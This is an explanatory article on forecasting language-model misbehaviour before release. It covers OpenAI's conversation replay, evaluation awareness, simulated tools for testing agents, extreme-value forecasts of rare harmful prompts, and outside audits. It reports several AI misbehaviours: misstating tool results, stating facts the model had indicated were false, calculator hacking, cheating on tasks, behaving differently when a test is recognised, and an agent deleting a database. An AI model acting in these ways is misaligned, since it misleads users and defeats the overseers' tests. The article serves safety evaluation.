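| Fault, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Stating facts the model had indicated were untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
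| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |

The fault with tool results became three times as common, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. But the simulation's gain over the simplest possible forecast on this fault was almost exactly offset by its loss on untrue facts, where it predicted a fall and the rate rose. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have performed about equally well overall. The simulation may still be useful, but OpenAI has yet to show that it generally beats the simplest possible forecast. Its error on emotional dependence is also troubling, given what had happened to some ChatGPT users in 2025.

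The largest error was for calculator hacking, which occurred at 21 times the forecast rate. A developer relying on the simulation would have expected the fault to almost disappear. The researchers attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service. They suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the software that served customers, which they have since addressed. They calculate that the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfectly faithful simulation. Anthropic's server faults in 2025 also made an unchanged model behave differently.

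The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They then found and corrected two mistakes in their comparison figures, both of which had favoured the simulation.

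| Version of the forecasts | p-value against assuming no change | p-value against the older tests |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrected comparison figures | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts that the team made entirely before release were not significantly better than either alternative at the usual 0.05 threshold. The final version beats the older tests, but the researchers say this result should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Their openness about all three versions makes the research more trustworthy, but readers of OpenAI's shorter account learn only that the team preregistered the predictions.

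### When a model recognises a test

Replaying real conversations also helps with the problem of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is.

The researchers measured how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise different tests. They showed a fresh copy of the model real conversations, simulated ones and examples from several traditional tests, and asked it to judge whether each was a test. It judged 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones to be tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the examples from each traditional test. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py, gave many tests away. The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

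GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed a similar pattern. It discussed how others might be overseeing or grading the model in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones. In tests of whether the model would cheat to get a good score, its reasoning discussed oversight or grading 76% of the time.

This comparison was an easy case for the simulation because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a real release, the new model continues conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and a capable model might notice the change in style.

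In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Models do not always behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) uses "evaluation invariance" to mean that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested, and criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of tests but saying little about how that awareness affects its behaviour.

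Evidence on the effect is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, whereas people usually fear that models will do better in them. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, and the direction depended on whether the stated purpose was correct.

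peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a small experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls these findings "very tentative" after only a couple of days' work. They may be compatible with those of Hsu and Arnesen, since the added sentence also revealed what the benchmark measured.

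A developer can't correct a test score by subtracting a fixed amount for the model's awareness that it is being tested, because the effect may make the model look better or worse and can change from one version to the next. A test that resembles real use avoids much of this problem.

### Simulated tools for testing agents

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because it acts on other systems. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. For example, an agent like the one at PocketOS could delete a real database.

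OpenAI's researchers therefore used a second language model to imitate the tools. When the agent sends a command, this tool simulator writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. The researchers gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that it could repeat a real response if the agent sent the same command again
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands that did not need outside systems
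- a searchable collection of past commands and responses
- access to some network services that let it read information but change nothing

OpenAI tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used its coding agent. A judge model saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. Without the extra help, the judge wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. However, the judge and the tool simulator were both GPT-5.4, and a more capable model might spot differences that this judge missed.

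Realistic responses also seem to produce realistic behaviour. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the originals. OpenAI then used the method on GPT-5.5 before giving the model to employees and found more misbehaviour in most categories.

Simulated tools are good for finding out what an agent will try to do, but less reliable for predicting the consequences, especially when the agent does something new. A simulator could have shown an agent sending the command that deleted PocketOS's volume. But unless its records included a similar deletion, its account of what happened to the backups would have been a guess.

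### What old conversations cannot reveal

In OpenAI's experiments, the method could not measure faults rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. This limit matches the sample size of roughly 200,000 conversations for each of the older models. A fault at that limit would still occur about 50 times a day in a service with 10 million daily uses. Larger samples lower the limit, but even a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

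The researchers suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimated rates for the oversampling. This would save computing time, but it requires knowing which conversations are risky. It also would not help with dangers that arise only from new abilities.

People's requests change when a product changes. Conversations with a chatbot that cannot edit photographs contain few requests to undress people in photographs, even if many will arrive once it can. News events and school holidays also change what people ask for. Rates often varied more from week to week within one GPT-5 version than between successive versions, although OpenAI was also adjusting its system prompts during those weeks. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

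The counts also depend on the grader, which often needs the model's written reasoning to decide whether the model deceived someone. For example, a false statement counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that it is untrue. If future models write down less of their reasoning, the measured rate could fall even if users receive just as many false statements.

### Extrapolating to rare failures

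A language model's answers to the same prompt vary, so researchers can learn something about a rare failure before it happens. A prompt that leads to a refusal 999 times may produce a dangerous answer on the next try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a particular behaviour. They measure this probability for a few hundred prompts and use the highest values to predict how dangerous the worst of many thousands of prompts will be.

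The calculation converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. For the highest scores, the method assumes a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. The slope a is negative, since fewer prompts exceed a higher score. Among n prompts, the worst should have a score that about one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) equal to 1/n gives its score and then its elicitation probability:

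ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

(The paper prints the first of these formulas with a minus sign before b, apparently by mistake.)

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. These probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent shrinks in size by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Because the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by a quarter again each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

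| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | about 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 2% | Forecast |

The worst prompt in the test would produce the behaviour once in 1,000 tries, so the testers might never see it. But among 100,000 users' prompts, they should expect one prompt that produces it about once in 50 tries.

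The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent random values tends to follow one of three distributions. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the probability that the largest value is at most x is exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)), where μ and β are constants. For large x, the probability of exceeding x is close to exp(−(x − μ)/β), whose logarithm is a straight line in x with slope −1/β.

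Jones and colleagues expect the scores to follow the Gumbel distribution, although the theory does not rule out the other two. They draw an analogy with how steadily language models improve as developers train them on more data. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but only experiments can show whether it works.

In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their extreme-value method, which concentrates on the highest scores, underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

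Some forecasts were wrong by a very large margin. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, corresponds to a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the simpler method. Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one exact sentence, which is easy to compute but lower than the probability of any useful answer. A smaller experiment counted any answer that contained a key piece of information, regardless of wording. In 75% of cases in that experiment, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

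The method also worked for behaviour without an attacker. The researchers gave a Claude model many different system prompts, such as instructions to act as a health or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it does as an agent.

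All these forecasts assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same source. This may be roughly true for ordinary users if a developer builds the test from recent conversations, but it isn't true for attackers, who change their prompts after seeing what fails. The test also has to be large enough to include the start of the extreme range, and a line fitted through only ten points can shift a lot if one of them is unusual.

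The experiments extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000. A developer that tests 1,000 prompts and expects a billion would have to extrapolate by a factor of one million. Jones and colleagues think this should work, but they could not check it because generating so many prompts would cost too much. For now, a forecast of serious trouble among 100,000 prompts is a good reason to fix the model, but a reassuring forecast is a weaker reason to release it, because it could be wrong by a factor of 50 or more.

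### What outside auditors can do

Auditors outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, but they can use public ones. The researchers tried this with WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The people in these conversations got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let researchers publish their chats without their names. Three GPT-5 versions each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 of the conversations.

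Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat predictions were right about which would misbehave less, against 50% by chance. They are useful for finding large differences between models, but too imprecise to confirm that a developer has made a fault a third less common.

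Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning. For faults such as deception, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1. The difference was not statistically significant, so an auditor without access to the reasoning can still learn something.

Public conversations are useful mainly because auditors can give the same ones to models from different companies. But WildChat records conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, and nobody has shown that it predicts the behaviour of other companies' models as well as it predicts that of OpenAI's. WildChat also contains no agent sessions, and people ask for different things now than they did in 2023. The researchers call for newer public collections that include tool use.

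Companies that deploy a model often have better test material in their own chat logs. The furniture retailer handles 8,000 chats a day, so it collects 200,000 in 25 days. When its supplier offers a new model, the retailer could replay those chats through it, if its privacy rules allow, and count wrong statements about refunds before any customer sees one. It would need to keep the order records as they stood at the time of each chat, because a parcel that was late in March will have arrived by April.
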